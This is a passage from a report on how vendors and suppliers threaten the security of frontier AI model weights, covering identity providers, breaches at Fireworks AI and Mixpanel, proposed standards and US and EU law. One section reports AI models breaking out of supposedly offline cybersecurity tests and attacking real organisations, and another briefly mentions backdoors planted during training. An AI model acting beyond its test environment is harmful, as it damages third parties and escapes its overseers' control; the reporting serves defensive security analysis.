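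Ideas are also harder than weights to keep away from vendors. A developer can store its weights on a few servers, but its ideas are in code, documents, chats and its staff's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that even AI coding assistants might reveal information to employees who should not see it, and at the fourth of their five levels of protection they would ban assistants that run on outside servers. Vendors near the bottom of the ranking for weights, such as vendors of connected applications and remote support tools, are therefore among the most dangerous for ideas.

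RAND counted leaks of actual model weights from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. Both companies had given copies to people outside the company, and in each case someone passed a copy on. Neither leak involved a security vendor or required anyone to get past a login system or a limit on outgoing data.

### What the lack of a known theft shows

No one is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights by breaking into a vendor. This is fairly good evidence that criminals have not done it often. Criminal groups tend to demand a ransom, offer stolen data for sale or boast about the theft, and many people would notice if a leading model appeared online.

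The absence of publicly known thefts is much weaker evidence about governments. A state could run a stolen model privately, and the developer would still have its own copy. RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay hidden for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. A developer might also discover a theft and keep quiet. OpenAI's 2023 break-in became public only through the press, more than a year later.

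A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the chance that a theft has happened is p, and the chance that such a theft would have become public by now is d. If no theft is public, the chance that one has happened falls to

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

As an example, the starting estimate that a theft has occurred could be 20%. If nine in ten thefts by criminals become public, the lack of news lowers the estimate for criminal theft to about 2%. If only one in five thefts by states becomes public, the estimate for state theft falls only to about 17%.

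Developers could gather better evidence that their weights are secure than the absence of known breaches. RAND suggests running software next to the weights that constantly tries to send data to the internet, which would reveal a failure in the limits on outgoing data before an attacker found it. It also suggests placing fake copies of the weights where no employee has a reason to open them, so that any access sets off an alarm. Many experts doubt that such decoys work, and an attacker who controls the cloud provider might be able to identify the real copies by how often the servers read them.

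## Redundancy and limits on what a vendor can do

Decoys and leak tests can reveal that a safeguard has failed, but they don't keep a failure at one vendor from exposing the weights. To prevent that, a developer can add a second vendor or give each vendor less power. However, one common way of adding a vendor makes theft easier.

### A backup or a countersigner

An AI developer that relies on one identity provider for logins to its weight storage could add a second provider as a backup, to let employees in when the main one is down. An attacker could then get in by breaking into whichever company is weaker. The developer could instead use the second provider as a countersigner, so that the storage opens only if both providers confirm the login. An attacker would then have to break into both.

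Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Say each provider has a 3% chance per year of a breach that would let an attacker forge logins. With a backup, the attacker gets in if either provider fails:

1 − 0.97² ≈ 5.9%

With a countersigner, both have to fail. If the two failures are independent, the chance is

0.03² = 0.09%

Real vendors are rarely that independent, because one event can defeat both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If a tenth of each provider's 3% comes from such events, the chance that both fail is about

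0.003 + 0.027² ≈ 0.37%

This risk is four times what it would be if the providers failed independently, but one-eighth of the risk of relying on one provider. Most of the remaining risk comes from shared events, so a third provider would lower the total only to about 0.30%. Halving the risk from shared events would lower the total to 0.23% without a new contract.

The calculation also leaves out the fact that an attacker who has broken into one provider has a good reason to attack the other. If the attacker then had a one-in-five chance of success, the yearly risk would be about 1.2%, less than half that of a single provider but far above 0.09%.

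A countersigner also causes more lockouts. Suppose each provider is down for 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance of a break-in | Yearly time without logins |
|---|---|---|
| One provider | 3% | 8.8 hours |
| Backup, independent failures | 5.9% | 32 seconds |
| Backup, a tenth of failures shared | 5.6% | 53 minutes |
| Countersigner, independent failures | 0.09% | 17.5 hours |
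| Countersigner, a tenth of failures shared | 0.37% | 16.6 hours |

A developer could reasonably use a second identity provider as a backup for email and require its approval, along with the first provider's, for access to weight storage, since few people open the weights by hand. Requiring both approvals is harder for programs. Inference servers load weights at all hours, so an outage at either provider could interrupt service to customers. But if the servers needed only one provider's approval, an attacker would target their accounts instead of employees' accounts.

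*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies the countersigner idea to encryption. The draft, from a non-profit group, the SL5 Task Force, describes how a developer might reach the highest of RAND's security levels. Data travelling between two sites must pass through at least two encryption devices in sequence, each from a different supplier, so an eavesdropper has to defeat both. The devices block all traffic when they break, so either one can cut the link. The draft has not yet settled how to provide spares. According to the NIST guidance it builds on, mixing technologies also adds complexity, which can lead to mistakes.

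### Suppliers behind the suppliers

A developer can estimate the shared part of the risk only if it knows what its vendors have in common. The login broker WorkOS discovered some of its weak points on 20 October 2025, when part of Amazon's cloud, AWS, failed in Northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* puts the start at 06:48 UTC. Logins through WorkOS began to fail two minutes later.

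WorkOS's *Service disruption on October 20, 2025* (2025) explains that the company's servers could not fetch their database credentials because Amazon's permission system was failing too. About half of single sign-on requests failed for two and a half hours. AuthKit, which displays login pages, failed completely. It ran on another company's hosting service, which Amazon's outage had also hit.

AuthKit failed again that evening for almost seven hours. WorkOS's engineers suspected the hosting company and tried to move AuthKit to another region, which did not help. After nearly five hours, they traced the failure to a company that supplied feature flags, which are remote switches that turn parts of a program on or off. AuthKit had been waiting for replies from this company before displaying a login page. The engineers had a fix 22 minutes later, but problems at the hosting company delayed the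 fix's release until 01:50. Both suppliers were still recovering from Amazon's failure that morning.

The two outages lasted more than nine hours in total, longer than the full year's downtime in the example above. They also affected companies that had no contract with Amazon for their logins. *Previous incidents* (2025), a status page from Onsite, a WorkOS customer, attributes the company's first login outage that day to AWS and WorkOS.

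Using a different cloud doesn't necessarily help. The software company incident.io ran its service on Google Cloud, but Hamilton says its SAML logins still failed because they relied on suppliers that used AWS. The same outage disrupted CipherStash's key management service, according to the company's *Ongoing ZeroKMS availability issues in us-east-1* (2025). A developer that used WorkOS to confirm logins and CipherStash to release encryption keys could have lost both that morning, though it might have considered them separate safeguards.

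Outages reveal dependencies that nobody had written down, and a developer can use each outage to check which of its safeguards failed together. But a vendor whose failure causes an outage can't necessarily be used to break in. For example, a feature-flag supplier that can freeze a login page may have no way to forge a login.

WorkOS promised to run all its services in several Amazon regions by the end of March 2026, and to keep logins working when its main database is down. The extra regions should protect it from another regional failure, though not from a fault or break-in that affects Amazon's whole cloud. Logins that work without the main database could let in an employee whose account an administrator has just cancelled.

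Different vendors can also share components. In 2024, two brands of hardware key had the same flaw because both used Infineon's cryptographic library. Thiergart and colleagues define different suppliers as different manufacturers, so two encryption devices containing the same chip could count as coming from different suppliers. They separately ask developers to investigate fourth- and fifth-party suppliers, which might reveal the shared chip.

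### One testing company for four developers

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers found that they shared a weak point outside their login systems, a vendor that tested their models. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each broken into outside organisations during cybersecurity tests with the startup Irregular.

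The tests were meant to run without internet access. OpenAI blamed a mistake in the settings of Irregular's test environment, in a statement quoted in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (Willison, 2026). The made-up target of one exercise also had the same name as a real website, so the model attacked the real one. Meta gave The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) a very similar explanation, and Anthropic attributed three cases to the same error. Google later confirmed three more from a test that Irregular had run in May (Willison, 2026, *Gemini Hacked Three Companies in First Known Breakout by Google’s AI*). Google builds more of its own security systems than its rivals do, but it still shared this supplier with them.

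The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) calls Irregular a single point of failure. EDRM (2026) argues that containment failed in different ways in that summer's incidents, so they should not be treated as one escape repeated several times. But EDRM includes a case at the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which is not among the companies that named Irregular. The developers' own statements suggest that the incidents in tests Irregular ran had one mistake in common. Irregular said that the incidents involved no sophisticated attack and that it had resolved the problems.

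Nobody reported that the models or Irregular had leaked any weights, but the case is a good example of common-cause failure. It was sensible for each developer to hire a respected specialist, but all four were exposed to the same error because they hired the same one. Detection was also poor. Anthropic said that neither of the two affected organisations it had reached by then had noticed the intrusion.

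The people who work on weight security also overlap. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* notes that the company's chief executive co-wrote RAND's 2024 study, and Thiergart and colleagues thank Irregular's technology chief, along with security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. This is unsurprising in a small field and is not evidence of wrongdoing. But if the people who write the standards, test the models and run the defences all overlook the same danger, a second reviewer from that group may not catch it.

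### Valid credentials at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI runs and trains AI models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) presents the company's statements alongside those of three customers.

Uber had built a cloud storage area for Fireworks to use and had given the company credentials to open it. On 7 October an attacker used those credentials to read driver's licence data. Uber's alerts never went off, probably because the login was valid and came from an account that was supposed to read that data. Lilly (2026), in *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses*, reports that more than 149,000 people were affected.

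Fireworks found the misuse on 6 October but did not tell Uber until 9 October. Uber cut the connections that same day, but the attacker had already read the data on 7 October. An immediate warning might have prevented this part of the breach.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had a longer chain of failures. It had given Fireworks a key to storage that held records of coding agents' work. Some of the records contained passwords or keys that nobody had removed, and these led to a tampered extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Cursor's extension marketplace distributed the tampered extension for about 11 hours on 29 October. A tampered coding tool could plausibly get onto an engineer's laptop at an AI developer, even if that developer had never dealt with Fireworks.

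The note-taking company Notion also lost data. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers read chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its workspaces. All three companies traced their incidents to Fireworks, but David cautions that their public statements do not confirm that a single intrusion caused them all.

*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that on 23 October criminals attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and the next day used that company to reach the machines and take more customer data. The cloud company was a fourth party to Fireworks' customers, as LiteLLM had been to the AI developers that bought training data from Mercor.

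The attackers also accessed incomplete model weights for a limited number of accounts. Fireworks mainly serves open models, so these weights were probably worth much less than those of a frontier model. The group seems to have been after money rather than models, since Fireworks links it to the resale of stolen access to AI services. But the attackers could access the weights because customers had stored them with a vendor, and a developer's controls on its own storage don't protect copies kept elsewhere.

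### Keeping vendors away from the weights

A developer can run a separate identity system for the weights, with its own accounts and administrators, that does not accept logins from the company's usual identity provider. An attacker with a stolen Okta session or a forged company login could then get into email and code but not the weight storage. Employees would have to log in twice, and the company would have to remove each departing worker from both systems. The separation also has to extend to the help desk and the cloud account. If one support worker can reset both logins, or if the cloud provider's administrators can override the new system, an attacker can still reach the weights in one step.

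Customer-held keys limit the cloud provider's power over the weights. The provider stores the weights encrypted, while the developer keeps the master key in its own hardware or with another company. The key service must independently verify who is making each request, or someone with a stolen login can still decrypt the weights. The arrangement also creates new risks for the developer. If it loses the key, it loses the weights, and an outage at the key service, like the one at CipherStash, can stop jobs from starting.

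The weights also have to be readable while a model runs, so Thiergart and colleagues want confidential computing that the AI chip controls by itself. They point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on protections in the server's main processor and that commercial designs don't cover physical attacks. A developer that wants this changed has to persuade chip makers years in advance.

A developer can also block all connections between the servers that read weights and a vendor's cloud. This would stop hostile commands sent through an endpoint agent and close a route for stolen data. The developer would then have to bring in updates itself and hire people to review the security logs that the vendor's analysts would otherwise monitor.

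Thiergart and colleagues go further and ban all outside connections from the network around the weights. Inside that network, the servers that hold the weights sit in a smaller "weight enclave", which runs only code that has passed testing and has an approved signature. Even a vendor's repair technician would need a constant escort in the rooms that house this equipment. Researchers could no longer try out code interactively next to the weights, which many would find very frustrating.

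### Limiting stolen access

Vendors that keep some access can hold less valuable credentials. Binding tokens to a device would have stopped the attacker at Uber if they had copied Fireworks' credentials to another computer, but probably not if they were working from inside Fireworks' servers. Public accounts do not show which happened. Binding is also awkward for services that start and discard hundreds of servers a day, because each server needs its own key.

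In an analysis of a breach linked to the AI company Context.ai, Trend Micro recommends eliminating long-lived secrets and designing systems on the assumption that a provider will be breached. The intruder went unnoticed for about two months. Short-lived credentials would not have removed the intruder, but any copied credentials would have stopped working soon after the vendor closed off the intruder's way in. However, programs that use short-lived credentials have to renew them constantly, so they stop working if the renewal service fails.

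Delaying updates helps against malicious releases that someone else detects quickly. Waiting a day would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM versions of March 2026, which had nearly 47,000 downloads by VentureBeat's count. It would not have helped with the malicious SolarWinds updates, which went undetected for months.

A delay can also leave a known flaw unpatched, as happened at OpenAI's help forum. AI tools help attackers exploit such flaws sooner, so the safest waiting period is probably getting shorter. A developer can keep a one-day wait for routine updates and let an engineer approve an urgent fix after reading what it changes. It can wait longer on servers that hold weights and have no outside connections.

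Revoking credentials quickly limits the damage once a breach is known. When the AI monitoring company Braintrust found an intruder in one of its AWS accounts on 4 May 2026, it locked the account and replaced its own credentials. But Paganini (2026), in *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks*, reports that Braintrust also had to ask customers to replace the keys they used to connect to AI models. A customer can do this quickly only if it knows which programs use each key. Otherwise it has to choose between leaving a stolen key active and breaking an important program.

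Vendors face the same choice. Fireworks cancelled many credentials and temporarily switched off customers' self-service uploads and downloads for some products, according to the Chinese news report *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). David advises companies to practise cutting off a vendor. A practice run would show an AI developer, before an attack, whether its training jobs keep running without that vendor.

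Emergency accounts let administrators in when a vendor is down or no longer trustworthy. They are essential for a developer that uses a countersigner, because an outage at either the vendor or the countersigner would otherwise lock everyone out. But an emergency account that can open the weights on its own gives an attacker another way in, just as a backup vendor does. If the account had a 0.5% yearly chance of misuse, it would raise the 0.37% risk in the earlier example to about 0.87%.

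A safer emergency account would be able to repair the login system but not read the weights. The developer could split the account's credentials between two people. The developer would also need to test the account regularly, because people tend to discover a forgotten password or a dead hardware key only during an emergency.

### Building in-house or buying

A developer that finds these limits too weak could build its own login service or security monitoring software. It would then not have to trust a vendor's employees or rely on a vendor key that also gives access to thousands of other companies. An attacker could not buy a copy of the system to practise on.

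Specialist vendors, however, have advantages that are hard to match. An endpoint security company learns from attacks on thousands of customers. Popular products also attract independent researchers such as Dirk-jan Mollema, who found the 2025 Entra ID flaw. Outside researchers would be unlikely to find a similar flaw in a private login system before attackers did.

Google's experience shows both a limit and a benefit of building a login system in-house. When Chinese hackers broke into the company in 2009, they reportedly took source code for Gaia, the system that handled logins to most of its web services. They do not appear to have taken users' passwords, but the code could have helped them look for flaws. Building the system in-house had not kept it safe from a state. However, Google could redesign it without waiting for a supplier, and the Cyber Safety Review Board later praised the redesign.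 Few AI developers could spare as many engineers as Google for such a project.

Systems built in-house also use a lot of outside code. OpenAI's own process for signing Mac apps, for example, downloaded a malicious version of the Axios software library. AI models make replacements for such components easier to write, but someone still has to check and maintain them.

Thiergart and colleagues reserve custom development for critical components where the supply chain risk is unacceptable. They want the developer to keep the source code, build instructions and tests so that it can maintain those components. For encryption between sites, they prefer certified devices from established suppliers. It makes sense for AI developers to follow the same division and buy laptop security and hardware keys, because specialists have had years to find mistakes in their products. The small program that controls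 who may open the weights is a good candidate for custom development, since it has few functions and no outside company needs access to it.

OpenAI built a gate of this kind, AccessManager, but in 2024 its logins and storage still depended on Microsoft. A developer that builds its own gate also has to make sure its cloud provider cannot open the storage without going through the gate.

### Proposals for the highest security level

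Stopping a top-priority state operation would take most of these measures at once. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo, 2025), by one of the people behind RAND's study, proposed a national effort to reach that level of security in the United States. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart described a group of about 40 people who wanted to make this level possible for American AI developers within three years.

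By its March 2026 draft, the group had about 100 people working on the technical side. The group wants developers to be able to reach the highest level by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The draft focuses on work that takes years, such as constructing shielded buildings and influencing chip designs. Its acknowledgements include OpenAI's security chief and a deputy security chief of Anthropic, although this does not imply that they endorse the draft.

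The design would block most of the vendor attacks seen so far. An attacker with a forged login would have no internet connection through which to use it, and a hostile update could not arrive through a vendor's cloud. Hardware would also limit the flow of data out of each weight enclave. Tampered equipment and bribed staff would remain serious dangers, and private companies probably cannot vet their employees well enough without government help.

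It would also be hard to run a business this way, because a network with no outside connections cannot serve the public. The draft is written mainly for a developer that uses its best models internally to automate AI research, and a model sold to customers would have to run somewhere less protected. Each enclave has to fit in a single building, and transfers between buildings that exceed the data cap must use encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues admit that these rules could make it impossible to train one model across several sites. They have not yet set the caps.

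A cap on outgoing data also doesn't stop an attacker who wants to alter a model rather than steal it. Someone who took over a program in the training system could try to give the model a hidden loyalty or a backdoor without copying anything out. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes standards against this kind of tampering, with two levels matched to the same state attackers as SL4 and SL5. One protection it suggests is verifying that the weights in use are the ones the developer approved. This would catch a vendor's software changing a finished model, but it would miss tampering during training, because the developer would have approved the altered weights.

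## Vetting vendors and holding them to account

A developer that cannot reliably detect tampering after training has to judge a vendor before letting the vendor's software into the training system. It can rarely inspect the vendor's systems itself, so it usually collects an auditor's report, a certificate and a completed questionnaire, then signs a contract that sets out what the vendor must do if something goes wrong.

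### What the usual checks establish

A company that orders a SOC 2 Type II report has a lot of influence over what the auditor examines. OneSignal, which sends notifications for other firms' apps, describes in *SOC 2 Type II* how it focused on security, confidentiality and privacy, and worked with an auditing firm to identify where it needed controls. Customers should therefore check that a vendor's report covers the systems they will depend on. A vendor could get a clean report on its main product that leaves out the support system where it keeps customers' session tokens.

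An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that a company has an organised way of finding and managing its security risks. It is weaker evidence that the company has dealt with any particular risk. Schellman's *Segment ISO 27001 Certificate* (2021), which the auditor issued to a customer-data company, warns readers not to treat it as a guarantee against breaches.

Questionnaires record the vendor's own answers, which can go out of date. Mixpanel, the analytics firm whose breach affected OpenAI in 2025, has a self-assessment in a public registry. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Mixpanel, Inc* (2020), Mixpanel last updated its entry in June 2021, more than four years before the breach.

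A penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break into the vendor's systems, is better evidence than a questionnaire because it can reveal weaknesses the vendor did not know about. But the testers work for a limited time on an agreed list of systems, which may omit a forgotten internal tool.

A software bill of materials lists the components inside a product. JPMorganChase's *Modernizing third party risk management* calls these "ingredient lists" and asks for them in machine-readable form. When someone discovers a malicious version of LiteLLM, for example, a customer with such lists can find out within minutes which of its products contain it. The lists have to cover more than a product's own dependencies, though, because a list of Discourse's would have missed the faulty image library in OpenAI's help forum. The lists also don't warn of a stolen credential like the one at ConnectWise.

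### Mixpanel's certificates and its breach

OpenAI used Mixpanel to study how people used platform.openai.com, where software developers manage their access to OpenAI's models. On 8 November 2025, Mixpanel detected a text-message phishing campaign. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the attackers used a phishing text to get into some of Mixpanel's internal systems and reach customer data.

OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) reports that Mixpanel discovered the intruder on 9 November. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, but did not share the affected dataset until 25 November, 16 days after the discovery. OpenAI informed the public the next day. The dataset included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers, but not chats, passwords, API keys or session tokens. OpenAI first said the incident affected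 API users, then clarified in December that it also affected some ChatGPT users, such as people who had sent questions to its help centre.

None of this could have brought a thief much closer to model weights, but a 16-day wait would have been disastrous with more sensitive data. A thief could copy a one-terabyte model in less time than that, even at 10 megabits per second.

Mixpanel's *Security Overview* listed a SOC 2 Type II report and certificates for ISO 27001 and ISO 27701, a privacy standard, before and after the breach. Mixpanel also promises a yearly penetration test in its data-protection terms. These claims may all be accurate, because an employee can fall for a convincing phishing message even when an auditor has confirmed that the company trains its staff to recognise them.

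OpenAI might have learned more by asking whether any Mixpanel employee could log in without a passkey. Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident* lists a password reset for all employees among the company's fixes, so passwords evidently still played some part in its logins. Hardware keys stopped a similar text-message attack on Cloudflare in 2022.

One breach cannot show whether certificates reduce risk in general. Most vendors that sell to large companies hold them, so many breached vendors would be certified even if the audits reduced risk.

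### What ending the contract can repair

OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its production services and then stopped using the company altogether. It also began wider security reviews of its vendors and raised its requirements for them. ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for 'swift move' in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach* quotes Jake Moore, an adviser at the security firm ESET, praising how quickly OpenAI alerted its users. The praise seems fair for what OpenAI did once it had the data, but its users still learned of the theft more than two weeks after Mixpanel did.

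Dropping a vendor stops new data from reaching it and gives other vendors a reason to be careful, but it does not recover data already stolen. OpenAI had to warn its users to expect phishing messages that used the stolen details. A former vendor may also keep old records in backups unless the contract requires it to delete them and somebody checks. Any access tokens the vendor holds remain valid until the customer cancels them separately.

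Replacing a vendor after a breach may not make the customer any safer. A vendor that has just suffered a public breach has probably reset its credentials and hired investigators, while its competitor may have the same weakness and not know it. The customer also needs the old vendor's help to find out what happened, and will have less influence over that vendor once it stops paying.

OpenAI could drop an analytics service quickly because little else relied on it. Replacing an identity provider means reconnecting every application and re-registering every employee's login key, which can take months. The vendor knows this, so a customer's threat to leave is less convincing.

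### Security ratings

Some companies scan other firms' internet-facing systems and sell scores for their security, much as credit agencies rate borrowers. These scores are somewhat predictive of breaches. Bitsight, a leading seller, examined more than 27,000 companies and nearly 3,000 breaches and found that companies with high ratings were less likely to suffer a publicly disclosed breach. A study by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan found that 14 of Bitsight's measures, including its overall rating, correlated with security incidents (described in ProgramBusiness, *Study Finds Significant Correlation Between Cybersecurity Ratings and Incidents*, 2022).

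Bitsight published both results, and it profits from them. One author of a more academic paper also used to work at Bitsight, as Campanelli explains in *Research Paper Validates Security Ratings' Correlation to Likelihood of Breach*. The academic paper compared outside measurements with botnet infections, in which criminals control a company's computers remotely. These infections are a poor proxy for quiet theft by a state, which is harder to observe.

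*Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk* (Hu, Levi and colleagues, 2022) combined outside ratings with data on each company's digital suppliers, and found that features of a company's supply chain were significant predictors of breaches. A customer that looks only at a vendor's own security may therefore miss part of the risk.

A correlation across thousands of companies is less useful for choosing one vendor. Bitsight's figures work out to about 11 breaches per 100 companies. Suppose half of those companies have low ratings and suffer breaches three times as often as the rest. The rates would be 16.5 per 100 for low-rated companies and 5.5 for high-rated ones. A developer that bought only from the high-rated half would halve its risk compared with choosing at random, but a quarter of all breaches would still happen at high-rated companies.

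Outside scans also cover only part of a vendor's systems. They might have found the WorkOS customer lookup tool because it was reachable from the internet, but they could not have shown how Drift stored its customers' tokens or what role ConnectWise's backup application assigned itself.

### What a developer could demand

A contract can require things that certificates and ratings do not measure. Each demand below would have helped in an earlier case.

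| Demand | Earlier failure | What might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Full security logs at no extra charge | Microsoft's stolen signing key, 2023 | More victims could have noticed the strange mailbox access themselves |
| Notice within hours of a suspected breach | Fireworks AI, 2026 | Uber could have cut the connection before the attacker read its data |
| Customer approval of each support session | BeyondTrust and the US Treasury, 2024 | A check on the Treasury's own computers could have blocked the attackers' sessions |
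| The right to test the vendor's systems | OpenAI's help forum, 2026 | OpenAI's testers could have started from a hijacked forum server |
| Screening and monitoring of vendor staff | CrowdStrike's insider, 2025 | CrowdStrike might have caught the employee sooner |
| A list of the vendor's important suppliers | WorkOS's outages, 2025 | Customers could have seen that logins depended on a feature-flag company |
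| A rehearsed cut-off | Braintrust, 2026 | Customers would have known which programs used each key |

If the notice period in a vendor's contract starts only when the vendor confirms a breach, the developer may wait a long time to hear about it. In 2023, Okta took more than two weeks to confirm its breach after the first customer warned it. A better clause starts the period when the vendor reasonably suspects a breach, although the developer will then receive some false alarms. The clause should also set a deadline for handing over the affected data, because Mixpanel apparently warned OpenAI early but took 16 days to show it what the attackers had taken.

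Vendors have a good reason to resist outside testing, because many customers share the same servers and a careless tester could expose another customer's data or interrupt its service. A vendor can offer testers a separate copy of its system, but the copy might lack the old tools and mistaken settings that an attacker would look for.

Staff screening also offers limited protection, because a background check covers only an employee's past and a criminal may offer them $25,000 years later. JPMorgan's Shiembob and Connell ask the bank's suppliers to train employees regularly on the tactics of insiders, criminal groups and states. For an endpoint agent, a developer could also require two vendor employees to approve every update, so that bribing one would not be enough.

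No developer could review all its fourth parties. A study by the ratings firm SecurityScorecard, described in Industry Today, found that companies typically have 60 to 90 times as many indirect supplier relationships as direct ones. At that ratio, a developer with 50 vendors would have 3,000 to 4,500 indirect relationships. It would do better to ask each vendor to name only the suppliers that can affect logins, software updates or stored secrets.

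Many organisations have not even got that far. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by Plexal and Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, draws on a survey of only 18 people from 13 organisations. Of these respondents, 78% (probably 14 people) had limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain, and 28% (probably five) had changed vendors over trust or compliance problems.

### JPMorgan's letter and bargaining power

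Large banks have made such demands for years. JPMorganChase's *Supplier Code of Conduct* gives the bank the right to monitor and audit suppliers, end the relationship and seek compensation. The bank's *Minimum Control Requirements* (2022) also sets security controls, but it states them in general terms and lets each supplier choose how to meet them.

Even so, the bank's security chief, Patrick Opet, appealed to suppliers publicly in *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (Opet, 2025), dated 26 April. He complained that companies often have little choice but to rely on a few large providers of online software. These providers compete to release new features quickly, and security suffers. Several of the bank's suppliers had incidents in the three years before the letter, and the bank cut off some of those suppliers.

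Opet was especially worried about delegated access. The letter gives the example of an AI calendar service that connects to a company's email with an access token. The permission may be read-only, but an attacker who compromises the service can still read confidential messages. Companies used to keep outside connections in a separate layer, away from their internal systems, and Opet argued that these tokens bypass that layer. Four months later, thieves used Drift's tokens in this way.

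In the letter, JPMorgan's CISO asked suppliers for continuous evidence that their controls work, instead of "annual compliance checks". The CISO also urged customers to reject risky integrations until something better is available, and pointed to existing options such as confidential computing and running a vendor's software in the customer's own cloud account. Mark Townsend, co-founder of the technology firm AcceleTrex, agreed that a lot can change inside a vendor's systems in a year, but told Alger (2025), in *JPMorgan Chase & Co. CISO writes open letter to third-party suppliers*, that little would improve until more customers made the same demands.

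If JPMorgan struggles to get what it wants from suppliers, an AI developer will probably struggle too. Identity and endpoint vendors usually charge by the user or device, so a developer with a few thousand employees is a fairly small customer. It has more influence over small vendors, and some influence over larger ones that want to use its name in their marketing, as Yubico and Cisco use OpenAI's. Vendors would find it harder to refuse if several developers asked for the same terms.

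Compensation is a poor substitute for these terms, because the thief would still have the model and because vendors commonly limit their liability to some multiple of the customer's fees. If a developer paid $2 million a year and the limit were twice that, it could recover at most $4 million after a theft, about a twentieth of the reported cost of training GPT-4 in 2023.

### What the law requires

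Three US states have passed frontier AI laws that cover weight security, but these laws place duties on developers and address vendors only indirectly. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect "unreleased model weights" from theft or tampering by insiders or outsiders.

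The law does not define which suppliers count or set any standard for them. "Unreleased" most naturally means any weights the developer has not given out, including those of a model that customers use online, but a developer could try to argue that it means only the weights of models not yet on the market. Developers may redact details that would endanger their security, provided they explain in general terms what they removed and why. Redaction is sensible because a public list of the vendors protecting the weights would help attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from judging the choice of vendors.

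New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after the governor signed its final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires developers to describe their weight security, this time in detail. A developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a repeat violation. Developers must also file a statement with the state that names their owners and contacts, but they don't have to name their suppliers in it.

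New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California's general limit is 15 days, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. In New York, however, the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a government broke in through an identity provider and quietly copied a model, that would not meet this part of the definition. New York's law also lets a developer argue that someone else, such as a vendor, was responsible for any harm. That could be fair to a developer that chose its vendors carefully, but it weakens the incentive to choose carefully.

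MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York dropped a requirement for outside audits. Illinois kept an audit requirement in its SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the developer's internal controls, including which employees and contractors are responsible for carrying out the framework. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the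 report. Illinois defines a reportable weight theft as narrowly as New York does.

An auditor with this access could read vendor contracts and ask which vendors can reach the weights. But the audit tests whether the developer has met the law's requirements, which include following the developer's own framework. If the developer makes no promises about vendors in that framework, the auditor has little to test the vendors against. Detailed promises expose a developer to more legal risk than vague ones, so the law may discourage useful commitments.

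The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further in some respects. It asks developers of the most advanced models to protect those models adequately against unauthorised access and theft throughout their life. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, this includes naming the kinds of attacker the developer is defending against and running background checks on employees and contractors. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* states that developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. A regulator would be much more likely to learn of a silent theft under this requirement than under the New York rule.

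The code is voluntary, and a developer can show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act, the law behind the code. ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the European Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026. A check on contractors could cover a vendor's technician who works inside a developer's data centre, but it is less clear whether it would cover the vendor's own engineers, who can send an update without entering the building.

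### Supervising vendors directly

By contrast, EU financial law lets regulators supervise the technology companies that banks and insurers depend on, through the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains that any firm providing technology services to a financial company counts as a supplier under the law, but only those that the regulators name as critical come under EU-level oversight. One of three European supervisory authorities then acts as each critical supplier's lead overseer.

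The authorities began their search for critical suppliers with the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They published the first list on 18 November 2025. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA* counts 19 companies on it. The list includes the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not Okta or CrowdStrike. Listed companies can face audits, risk management reviews, duties to report incidents and possibly on-site inspections, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge.

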